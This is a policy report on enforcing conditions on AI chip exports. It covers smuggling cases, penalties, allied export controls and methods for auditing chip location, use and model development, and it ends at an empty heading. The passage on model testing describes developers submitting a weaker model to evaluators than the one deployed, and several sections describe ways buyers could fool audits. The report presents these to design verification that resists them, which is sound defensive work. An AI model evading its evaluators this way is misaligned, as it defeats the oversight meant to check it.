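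The threat of losing American supplies got American inspectors into Chinese companies. The deadlines probably helped by making the threat more believable than a general warning. But the inspectors only confirmed that goods had arrived and that the buyer was genuine. Many of the companies also did ordinary commercial work, and Beijing had little reason to let them lose their supplies over a short visit. An audit of a leading AI developer would be a far bigger request.

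Buyers can also deceive inspectors they let in. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee in 2025 about smugglers who learned of upcoming inspections and passed off other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. Prosecutors allege something similar in the Supermicro case. In September 2025 BIS added 32 organizations to the Entity List, some of them for evading end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 32 to Entity List for Diverting Items to China, Russia* (2025). An inspector who arrives unannounced, or can authenticate the chips directly, would be harder to fool.

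### Penalties and blacklists

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, and courts can impose up to 20 years in prison. CNAS calculated that several known smuggling deals from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million.

A smuggler who buys $100 million worth of servers and sells them in China for one and a half to two times that, a markup Epoch AI considers plausible, makes a profit of $50–100 million. With a 25% chance of the maximum fine of $200 million, the expected fine is $50 million, so the smuggler breaks even at the lower markup and makes an expected $50 million at the higher one. Deterring smuggling at the higher markup would require a 50% chance of the maximum fine. The risk of prison also deters smugglers, but only those American authorities can arrest. The sales manager in the Supermicro case was still at large when prosecutors announced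 the charges.

Fines work better against established suppliers than against front companies, which can close. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 over hard drives it had sold to Huawei, and the design software firm Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university. Both had American assets and reputations to protect.

The Entity List is quicker, since BIS does not need to prove a crime in court. BIS added 80 organizations on one day in March 2025, according to its *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). But Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that before the Megaspeed listings in November 2026, Commerce had added no one since October 2025. Trump and Xi reached a trade truce at the end of that October, so the pause may have been meant to preserve it. If so, Washington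 had made enforcement negotiable, which would make any threat based on it less credible.

Rewards for informants could raise the chance of detection fairly cheaply. CNAS recommends copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. An informant would receive $20–60 million from a $200 million fine, more than most people in a smuggling scheme are likely to make from it. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create such a program.

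### What suppliers check themselves

Nvidia often knows more about its customers than BIS does because it helps them install large systems, keeps records of their purchases, and visits some of them. In one case, a broker arranged a $120 million order large enough to require an Nvidia inspection to make sure the buyer installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged diversions. The inspection was evidently not designed to establish where the servers would be a few months later.

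A supplier also has mixed incentives, because it gets paid whether or not the chips stay where they should. Bessent asked in November whether Nvidia had known its client and had made a robust effort to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". The company's board was already under pressure from several directions. On November 17 it created a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls, and it began looking for a new chief compliance officer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). On November 19 California's attorney general subpoenaed Nvidia about whether its chips had reached China and what it had told investors.

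These measures, and Nvidia's new demand that certain foreign cloud providers use its location software, could catch much that BIS would miss. They would be more convincing if Nvidia had adopted them when it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, rather than 17 months later during a scandal.

### What a small buyer can hide

The main cases differ in who noticed the problem and how quickly anyone acted.

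| Case | Quantity | Check that failed | First public action | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million; 1,776 chips reached China | Sellers' checks on the buyer | December 2025, about 14 months after sales began | Guilty pleas, seizures |
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion alleged, about 80,000 chips | End-user documents and inspections | March 2026, up to two years after sales began | One guilty plea; Liaw denies the charges |
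| TSMC dies in Huawei chips | Over 2 million dies reported | Foundry's check on who the design was for | October 2024, after an outside teardown | Sophgo on the Entity List |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Not established | November 2026, about two years after the investigation began | Seven companies listed, no charges disclosed |

Enforcement mostly came after the chips had been shipped. Exposing a network at that stage still stops its future shipments and may reveal its earlier ones, but a buyer that needs chips for only a few months of training may have finished before investigators arrive.

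The alleged smuggling is also highly concentrated. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list, or 89%. This is partly because a multibillion-dollar buyer attracts more attention than a student with six A100s, the smallest case on the list. Even so, a refusing state that wanted a frontier cluster would probably need a network on the scale of those two cases, because the other ten total only about 30,000 H100e, and repeating Grok 4's training in five months takes about 100,000.

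A small network can still do a lot. One broker on the list allegedly handled 4,800 H100e. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would take:

- about 8 months to repeat the training of Llama 3.1
- more than 8 years to repeat the training of Grok 4

Power use differs just as much. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, networking and cooling. The broker's 4,800 chips would draw under 7 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data center can supply. A cluster of 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts, and a country with a small power grid would struggle to hide it from satellites or from its own electricity company.

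China has less need to hide a large cluster than a smaller state that refuses audits. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. Once the chips are in the country, their owner can run them fairly openly, so American investigators have to catch the purchase or the shipment. A smaller state would have to hide the data center too, at least if it hoped to keep buying from the suppliers it had deceived. Enforcement in 2026 could therefore probably stop such a state from secretly building a frontier cluster, but not from getting a few thousand chips.

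## Whether supplier and transit states hold together

BIS can forbid a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, but it relies heavily on Taiwanese and Malaysian officials to notice one. The United States can withhold Nvidia's chips more or less alone, but it can't stop China from making a substitute on its own, because much of the equipment and memory needed comes from other countries. How long a condition on American chips stays effective therefore depends partly on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

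### What the other suppliers have matched

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licenses for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, and it later extended this requirement to two older models and some measuring equipment. But ASML still sells less advanced machines to China and services many of the machines already there. SMIC makes its best chips on machines it already owns, so a ban on maintenance would probably hurt it sooner than a ban on new sales. Such a ban would be expensive for the Dutch. China provided about 36% of ASML's €28 billion in sales in 2024, though the company expected that share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

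Japan has required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The rules don't name China, but it is not among the 42 countries that get easier treatment. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese equipment maker, earned about 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened the restrictions further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

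South Korea has mostly left it to the American foreign direct product rule to keep Samsung and SK Hynix from selling high-bandwidth memory to China. When BIS wrote a new version of that rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea. Both companies also make a large part of their ordinary memory at factories in China that need American equipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw their standing permission to bring in this equipment, but it later gave them yearly approvals for 2026. Washington can therefore put great pressure on Seoul, but so can Beijing, because the factories are in China.

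Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025, eight months after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor. Taiwan has less to lose from such controls than it once did, because the share of its exports going to China and Hong Kong fell from about 44% in 2020 to less than 30% in 2025.

Gaps between these countries' rules matter most where their firms compete. ASML has no rival in extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the Dutch government can withhold those machines alone. American and Japanese firms both sell machines that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it, so an American ban without a Japanese one may shift the sale to a Japanese firm. Joining a ban would cost each government's own firms revenue, which gives it an incentive to stay out, as Nordhaus described for climate policy.

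None of the four makes its sales conditional on an audit of the buyer's AI work. Taiwan has tried once to use chips in a political dispute. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, but it suspended them within days. Taiwan may only have wanted to get South Africa's attention, but a state that expected suppliers to back down that quickly would have little reason to admit inspectors.

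### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates has probably done more than any other buyer to satisfy Washington, and has received a lot in return. After G42 began phasing out Chinese hardware, the two governments signed an AI cooperation framework in May 2025. Reuters reported that the framework could let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

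In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. If each chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, a full order would give either company the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about six months. Commerce said the companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

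BIS went further in July 2026, when it moved the UAE out of two restricted country groups, including D:4, and into a group generally reserved for close allies and partners. The UAE still needs licenses for advanced chips, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists large exceptions. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive the chips without a license, and so can eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries. BIS reviews most applications for other Emirati buyers under a presumption of approval.

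A military is the buyer least likely to let outsiders examine its AI, yet the exemption for the armed forces removes the license application in which BIS might have asked for such access. The US government may have security arrangements with the Emirati military that make up for this, but the exemption does not require an independent audit.

G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, have the same access for 270 days. They must then become "U.S. companies" or ask BIS to keep them on the approved list. According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, the access expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts first. BIS will judge applicants partly on their ability to comply and their record, but The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the new process "undefined".

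For G42, becoming an American company could matter more than making another promise to BIS. If it moved its headquarters and records to the United States, American courts could order it to produce documents, and American investigators would not have to ask Abu Dhabi for help. But the Emirati state might then lose some control over its leading AI company. G42's decision will be a good test of how much it would give up to secure its supply of compute.

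Approved Emirati data centers also face limits on whom they can serve. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the November rule on remote access still applies to approved companies. Core42 would need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms.

Saudi Arabia has had a less generous deal. The July 2026 upgrade did not include it, so Humain still depends on licenses. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has reportedly promised that the company will not buy from Huawei. The Saudi government also raised its planned investment in the United States to nearly $1 trillion around the time of the chip approval. Investment does not show how the chips are used, but it may have mattered more than the safeguards.

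BIS is responsible for checking that G42 and Humain keep to their terms. The public can see who may receive chips in the UAE and roughly how many the 2025 approvals covered. The American and Gulf governments do not appear to have published the detailed security terms or the results of any checks. If BIS gets accurate reports and can visit the sites, it can carry out a chip audit and part of a use audit. No published term gives anyone the right to test the models that G42 or Humain trains.

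Supply clearly affected G42's choice of hardware, but how much the safeguards improved the UAE's status is less clear. BIS cited the UAE's efforts against diversion, but also its military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury. A state with the same safeguards but no such partnership might not get the same access.

### How the five new license states responded

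Malaysia responded with the most detailed plans. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of or through the country. On November 12, 2026, four days before BIS released the remote access rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government would write these duties into law, and The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that it expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027.

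These two figures would be a useful start to a chip audit. A data center with 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts when all of them are busy. If it drew only 3 megawatts for months, an inspector could ask whether the chips were idle or had been moved. Electricity use would not show who was using the chips, and Johari's ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. The analyst Royce Tan thought this was understandable because most operators had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies that provide only the building, power and cooling may not know who the final users are either.

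Malaysia plans to require disclosure only for chips under American export control, so the operator of a data center full of Huawei chips would not have to declare any of them. This is good evidence that the rule is meant to protect Malaysia's supply of controlled chips, because a government worried about AI itself would presumably want to know about every chip.

The government also seems willing to act against individual firms. It promised to tell data center operators not to serve companies that Washington had blacklisted, and finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Officials will have many operators to contact, since Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) counts 117 approved data center projects. These projects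 are important to Malaysia's economy. Data centers and cloud services made up 35% of the investment approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, in a worst case with six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed.

Singapore offered American officials more direct access. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that his government could help them check how companies in Singapore use their chips, as it had for the inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025. He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against firms that use it to get around them. According to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips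 were used there. Singapore can therefore show inspectors the few chips on its territory quite easily, but checks there would miss most of the chips its companies buy.

Singapore has not always received cooperation in return. Its police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, and digital minister Josephine Teo said they got very little help from Supermicro, which they believed was involved. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the police told their American counterparts about this. A transit state can hardly trace servers if the firm that sold them won't share its records, so Washington could improve enforcement by getting American companies to answer such requests.

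Indonesia was more guarded at first. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, told The Jakarta Post (*RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, 2026) that the country was nonaligned and used its chips in line with international law. Ten days later she urged data center operators to know both their customers and their customers' workloads. Knowing workloads goes further than the customer checks in the American rule, because it concerns what people do with the chips. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports no penalty for operators that ignore her and no inspector to check on them. The Indonesian government does not seem to have good chip records either. A researcher at CSIS Indonesia, quoted in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, recommended that it use import data to find out which data centers have the chips.

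Thailand has weaker legal tools. Its 2019 export control law mainly covers goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction, and it gives officials no obvious way to learn how a data center uses its chips. If the United States wants reliable audits there, it will probably have to send its own inspectors or help Thailand write new rules.

Brazil has offered the least. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that in November its officials were considering whether to challenge the license requirement or negotiate, and conceded that American control over these chips gives Washington great influence. The state technology company Serpro was also negotiating to install Huawei's Ascend chips in government data centers. Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* reports that Serpro tested them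 in November 2025, a year before the American rule, and that it will keep buying from Nvidia. So the rule did not push Serpro to Huawei, but Brazil will be better placed to refuse American terms if Huawei's chips work well.

Brazil also wants Chinese investment. ByteDance plans to use a data center in the state of Ceará that could cost more than 200 billion reais (very roughly $40 billion) over its lifetime. Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* explains that the US exemption for recommender systems might cover TikTok's use of the site, but the site's advanced chips would still need licenses. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that banks had stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. Lenders may therefore enforce the rule before any inspection takes place.

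| Government | What it accepted or offered | Who would check | Audit this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Security and reporting terms, measures against diversion | BIS | Chip audit, part of a use audit |
| Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting terms for Humain | BIS | Chip audit, part of a use audit |
| Malaysia | Disclosure of chip imports and electricity use | Malaysian ministries | Chip audit |
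| Singapore | Help with American checks on how companies use chips | BIS, with Singaporean officials | Chip audit, possibly part of a use audit |
| Indonesia | Advice to operators to know customers and workloads | Operators themselves | None so far |
| Brazil | No offer yet | Nobody | None |

The pattern supports the idea that dependent states will accept some inspection to keep their supply. It is weaker evidence about states that refuse audits, because Singapore and the UAE were already friendly to Washington and had never refused an AI audit. They also mostly agreed to monitoring of companies, many of them foreign, rather than of their own military or intelligence data centers.

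### Can buyers trust the United States?

Others besides Korean chipmakers found that American permission could change. Washington had also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and reversed its block on Nvidia's H20. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, then suspended the change within weeks. Each decision may have been sensible on its own, but a foreign data center takes years to build and pay for, and the rules may change in that time.

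The US government has also granted export licenses in exchange for money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration used a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States. The H200 rule requires chips bound for China to pass through an American laboratory for testing, which makes them imports that the government can tax.

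A government that earns a lot of money from a buyer has a reason to overlook a broken promise. If the tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of the Hopper chips that Nvidia sold China in the quarter to October 2026, it would have raised about $600 million, or 11 times what BIS was spending on export enforcement in a year.

Trump gave friendly buyers another reason to worry on November 20, 2026. He said American companies that build data centers abroad would face a "tremendous tax", because "China will take all of them". Gulf News quotes him as saying companies could still build abroad if they paid the tax. According to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will* (2026), he gave no details and had not yet told his officials.

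The tax would work against the Trump administration's own rules. The UAE deal gives license-free access to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and the November rule exempts American companies that file reports from the new license requirement in the five countries. Both encourage foreign governments to host American operators, which Washington can supervise more easily than local ones. A large enough tax would drive those operators home and leave the host with local or Chinese companies. Trump announced the tax so casually that it may never take effect.

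American companies can also cut off supply before any official tells them to. The Financial Times reported in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the pause may have been temporary, while data center operators worked out how to get a license. The pause affected Singapore days after its prime minister offered to help American inspectors. If the reports were right, cooperation did not protect a buyer even in the short run. Washington could fix this fairly easily by promising quick licenses to data centers that pass an inspection.

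### China's minerals and the trade truce

China can also threaten to withhold supplies. It produces nearly all of the world's new gallium, which goes into some specialized chips, and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, weapons and machinery. On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

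Beijing then used rare earths with more success. It began requiring export licenses for seven of them in April 2025, and carmakers soon ran short of magnets. In May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in July, after China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said resuming H20 sales was also part of the deal over magnets. Washington was evidently willing to loosen chip controls to get minerals.

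In October 2025 China announced a much broader rule that would have required licenses for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. The rule resembled the American foreign direct product rule, but applied to Chinese minerals instead of American technology. Trump and Xi reached a truce at the end of the month, under which China suspended the new rule and the United States suspended its 50% ownership rule. The United States had traded a control on companies for minerals, and it could trade away an audit condition the same way.

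By November 2026 the truce was under strain. NDTV reported during the Shenzhen summit that China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony would expire later that month, and that the two countries had until January 10, 2027 to extend the truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing should hold off on new rare earth controls and work with the friendlier people around Trump. But the Democratic Congress due to take office in January might press for tighter chip controls, whatever Trump had promised Xi.

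Other supplier states have faced similar pressure. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and several carmakers faced shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China began to allow shipments again. The case is more worrying because Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, which shows that China could harm a member of the supplier coalition over a decision about a single company without relying on control of advanced technology.

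Other countries besides China could also use minerals this way. Estado de Minas' *'Troco' em Trump* (2026) reports that Brazil, which has large rare earth reserves, was considering limiting the supply of rare earths and chipmaking inputs to the United States from January 2027. Brazil was objecting to American tariffs on its exports, not to the chip rule, but a government already in a tariff dispute with Washington has less reason to cooperate with it on chips.

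China's threat has the same weakness as the American one, because using it encourages buyers to find another source. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries will take years, so China should still be able to cause serious shortages in early 2027. If Washington wants to attach an audit to chip sales before then, it will probably also have to offer Beijing something for its minerals.

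## What a condition on chips lets an auditor see

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 100,000 Nvidia chips and agrees to let an auditor in. With existing methods, the auditor could establish fairly well how many of the chips are still in Malaysia. Finding out what the company runs on them is much harder. To judge the resulting AI models, the auditor would also need help from their developer, who may be only a customer of the company and may never have agreed to an audit.

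### Counting chips and locating them

Tao Burga of IFP wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The simplest remedy is a register in which the manufacturer lists the serial numbers it shipped and the buyer declares where it installed the chips. Inspectors then visit to check that the chips are there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say such inspections could start immediately, with cameras to show that declared chips don't leave between visits.

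Inspectors would not have to check every server. At eight chips each, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If 1% of the servers were dummies, an inspector who tested 300 at random would very probably find one:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The inspector would have to make each chip prove its identity cryptographically, because someone who only counts boxes will count the dummies too.

Timing signals could replace many of these visits. A trusted server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

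greatest distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

0.001 seconds × 300,000 km per second ÷ 2 = 150 km

Light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a chip that replies over fiber within one millisecond is within about 100 km. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

If a buyer moved a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from a landmark in Singapore, the chip's reply could not arrive in less than 17 milliseconds. The buyer could only delay the reply, which would make the chip look farther away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

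Estimates of location verification's accuracy vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best-case error of about 20 miles from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory location checks, gives about 50 miles, and Tang and Tran gave a few hundred for early prototypes. An error of 20 miles corresponds to only 0.2 milliseconds of delay, so an auditor needs nearby landmarks and predictable internet routes to achieve that accuracy. Any of these systems could distinguish Malaysia from China, but none could reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait.

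*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. GPS would be more precise, but IAPS considers timing signals harder to fake. It also recommends using them with a register of chips, which would show the auditor which chips have failed to respond.

An auditor can't easily tell why a chip doesn't answer. A smuggler may have taken it, or it may be broken, switched off or behind a firewall. A separate document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, notes that owners have to let the timing signals through their firewalls. If an auditor allowed 2% of a buyer's 100,000 chips to be silent at any time, the buyer could remove up to 2,000 of them unnoticed. The auditor could instead send someone to find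 each chip that stayed silent for more than, say, two weeks.

A more serious weakness is the secret key. Someone who extracts it can set up a small computer near the landmark to answer as the chip, and move the chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead. They re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests, which is promising. But an auditor would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, and some of their owners would be trying to fool the test.

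### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced American chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department wide discretion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" capable of revealing illegal diversion. Timing signals would qualify, as would "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds company attestations. Commerce could also accept companies' existing practices and waive some requirements to protect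 American competitiveness. Depending on what Commerce chose, the result could be a good chip audit or little more than a signed form. Rehman objects that the audits need not be unannounced, a fair objection given the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case.

The bill's duty to report suspected diversion covers any credible information, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This duty could help as much as the location checks, because Nvidia knows so much about its customers.

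The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could of course track the chips. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. CSET concluded in September that timing signals were the cheapest tracking option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

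By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Nvidia's own requirement, announced on November 30, covers newer cloud companies outside the United States that mostly rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". They must run Fleet Intelligence, software that estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will use it to verify chips' identities and locations when BIS inspects. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will also keep checking customers' sites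 after shipment.

The software monitored just over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalty for customers who ignore it. If Nvidia refused further sales to those customers, the software could give BIS a much better chip audit than it has now. But the results would go to an American company and the American government, and Chinese officials already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain back doors.

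### What the chips are doing

A use audit can start with a cloud provider's billing records, which show who paid and for how many chip-hours. But the customer may have rented the chips for someone else, and the records don't show whether the chips were used for medical research or to train a cyberweapon.

An auditor could try to classify workloads from outside, for example by measuring power. Power use often rises and falls regularly during training, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. But a buyer could smooth out this pattern by running useless calculations. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult against a well-resourced state, though more feasible if the auditor can see the code for a while and learn what each kind of work looks like.

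They are more hopeful about limiting the network. An auditor could let the chips in each group of 128 communicate freely but allow very little data in or out of the group. A model that answers users only needs to send out text, which is little data, whereas a large training run has to exchange updates for the whole model between groups.

Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens of text per second. At 4 bytes each, they need 0.4 megabytes per second. A limit of 10 megabytes per second would be ample for that, but Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and one exchange of updates at 2 bytes per parameter would take:

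810,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 81,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

Meta's training run made such an exchange every few seconds. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough to impose the limit without access to the buyer's code, though inspectors would have to visit to check that nobody had added a cable.

The limit has two weaknesses. Each group can still train on its own. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, nearly half of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Researchers are also finding ways to train with much less communication. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind reported a method that cut it by a factor of 500. An auditor would have to keep lowering the limit as these methods improved, which might eventually slow ordinary use.

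### Checking that the compute adds up

In another approach, compute accounting, the owner declares every large workload and the auditor checks that the declared work accounts for the chips' running time. To test a declared training run, the auditor can take a saved copy of the model from partway through, repeat a short stretch of training, and compare the results. Repeating a few hundred randomly chosen stretches would expose a developer who had invented a substantial part of the run. The auditor would need a small data center that both sides trusted, because the developer would have to hand over its data and code. Small differences in how chips round numbers can also make an honestly declared run hard to reproduce exactly.

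Then the auditor has to show that too little chip time remains for a secret project. In a year, 100,000 H100s provide 876 million chip-hours. Repeating the training of Grok 4 at 40% of peak speed would take about 350 million chip-hours, or 40% of the year's total, which would be very hard to hide in the accounts. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million, or 0.3%. If the auditor could account for only 95% of the chip-hours, the missing 5% would be enough to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 with some to spare. Accounting therefore works much better against a hidden frontier run than against one of the size that produced a very good model in 2024.

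A developer can also exaggerate how long its work took. If it declares that its chips ran at 30% of peak speed when they actually ran at 45%, a third of the declared time is free for undeclared work. In this example, that would be 292 million chip-hours, nearly enough to train a second Grok 4.

The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating achievable speed among the unsolved problems. It describes six layers of verification that could check one another. One uses security features in the chips. Two use outside devices, one with taps on the network cables and the other with sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

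Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology and could start much sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. This is a problem in states that refuse audits, where an engineer who talked to foreign inspectors might go to prison.

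Outsiders can sometimes learn about chip use without anyone's consent, as a group called UnemploymentLabs did when it linked Chinese models to Blackwell chips. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the software divides this job among the chip's processor cores, which leaves a pattern. Nvidia's Hopper data center chips have 132 cores, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. UnemploymentLabs repeated the procedure with different settings and compared the resulting patterns with those in published Chinese models. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that six models released since April matched Blackwell.

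The researchers say their findings don't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. A match identifies only the chips that created the initial weights. Blackwell chips probably did the training too, but a match doesn't prove it. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* adds that the method works only on models with published weights. A developer that wanted to avoid detection could keep its weights private or generate the initial random weights on a different chip.

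### Testing a model and proving it is the one in use

Besides testing a model for dangerous abilities, a development audit might review the model's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. If the argument assumes nobody can copy the weights out of the data center, an auditor has to check the data center's security as well as the model.

The developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing than the one it deploys. To prevent this, the evaluators can compute a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the chips that serve the public later report the same hash, and the auditor can trust the report, the tested model is the deployed one.

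Confidential computing, which some Nvidia chips support, can help when evaluators and developers don't trust each other. The evaluators could run their tests without seeing the model's weights, and the developer would not see the test questions. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that simple versions of this would be available soon, but that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

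Developers also update their models often, and every update changes the hash. Requiring a full evaluation each time would be slow, but exempting small updates might let a developer restore a dangerous ability the evaluators had asked it to remove. Even when evaluators have the right model, they may not find its worst capabilities. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can comply perfectly with a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a test, without removing the danger the rule was meant to address.

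A chip owner can give an auditor very little of this unless it develops the models itself. A supplier that wanted development audits would have to make the data center pass the condition on to its customers, much as BIS already makes sellers ask data centers about their customers.

### Building the rules into the hardware

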